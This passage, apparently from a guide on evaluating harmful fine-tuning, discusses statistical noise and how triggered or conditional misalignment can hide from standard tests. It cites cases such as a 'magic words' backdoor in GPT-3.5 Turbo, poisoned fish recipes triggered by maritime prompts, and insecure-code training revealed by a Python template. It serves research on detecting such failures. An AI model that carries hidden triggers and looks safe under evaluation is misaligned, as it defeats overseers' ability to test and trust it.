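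A study with one run per condition can use the variation across conditions as a rough guide to noise. The 104 benign controls of Domingues and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.063 on their scale from no change to the worst possible rate. That figure includes differences between models and datasets as well as the effect of the seed, but it suggests caution about any single pair of runs that differ by less than about 0.1.

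### When the runs do not differ

An interval of −1 to 21 points includes zero, so many papers would report "no significant difference", but it also includes effects large enough to matter. To argue that an effect is negligible, the researcher should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. With a standard deviation of 5 points, even ten seeds per arm give an interval that extends nearly 5 points on each side of the observed gap, so it would fit within those limits only if the gap were almost exactly zero.

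Even a narrow interval around zero does not show that the harmful data was safe. It compares the harmful run with only one control, which may itself have done a great deal of damage. For example, the most harmful-looking sample of Alpaca raised compliance slightly more than 100 truly harmful examples did. The harmful run may also have failed to learn its data, as Qwen3.8-27B did.

The test can miss the effect of harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues deliberately produced such a case in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with three "magic words" added to each request, together with 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. On the ordinary test, the resulting model appeared safer than the benign control, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% compared with 31.8% after training on Alpaca. With the magic words added to the test requests, its rate was 63.3%.

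In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues show that this can happen without a planted password. They built sets of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a set with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA. When they changed "Hey I feel bored" to a message about feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The natural control would replace the poisonous fish recipes with safe ones and use the same maritime questions.

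Failures were larger when insecure code was mixed with harmless chat data. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but at the 90% level the rate reached 43.3% when the system prompt asked for an answer in a Python template. Later training on harmless data reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

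*ContextLift* (2026) reports the same pattern for harmful data about security, law and medicine. Without any defence, 34–38% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Mixing general safety data into the training set cut this to 1.9–5.6%, but adding one sentence to the prompt that mentioned the training subject raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. However, if the added sentence turns the question into a request for medical advice, a bad answer may only be the model repeating the task it was trained on, rather than emergent misalignment.

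The measured difference between runs can also depend on the length of the test prompts. Studies disagree about whether mixing benign data into harmful fine-tuning prevents emergent misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigates why, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test, which uses short prompts, and no single property of the benign data explained it. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment at both model sizes, so a mixture that does better on short prompts may not do better on long ones.

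A cue usually makes a prompt longer, so the effects of cue and length are easy to confuse. Both arms should be tested on three versions of each question: unchanged, with an added sentence that resembles the training data, and with an added neutral sentence of the same length. In Dubiński and colleagues' educational-code experiment, the secure-code models received the same longer prompts and their misalignment stayed near zero, which is good evidence that length alone did not cause the 7.1% misalignment in the other arm.
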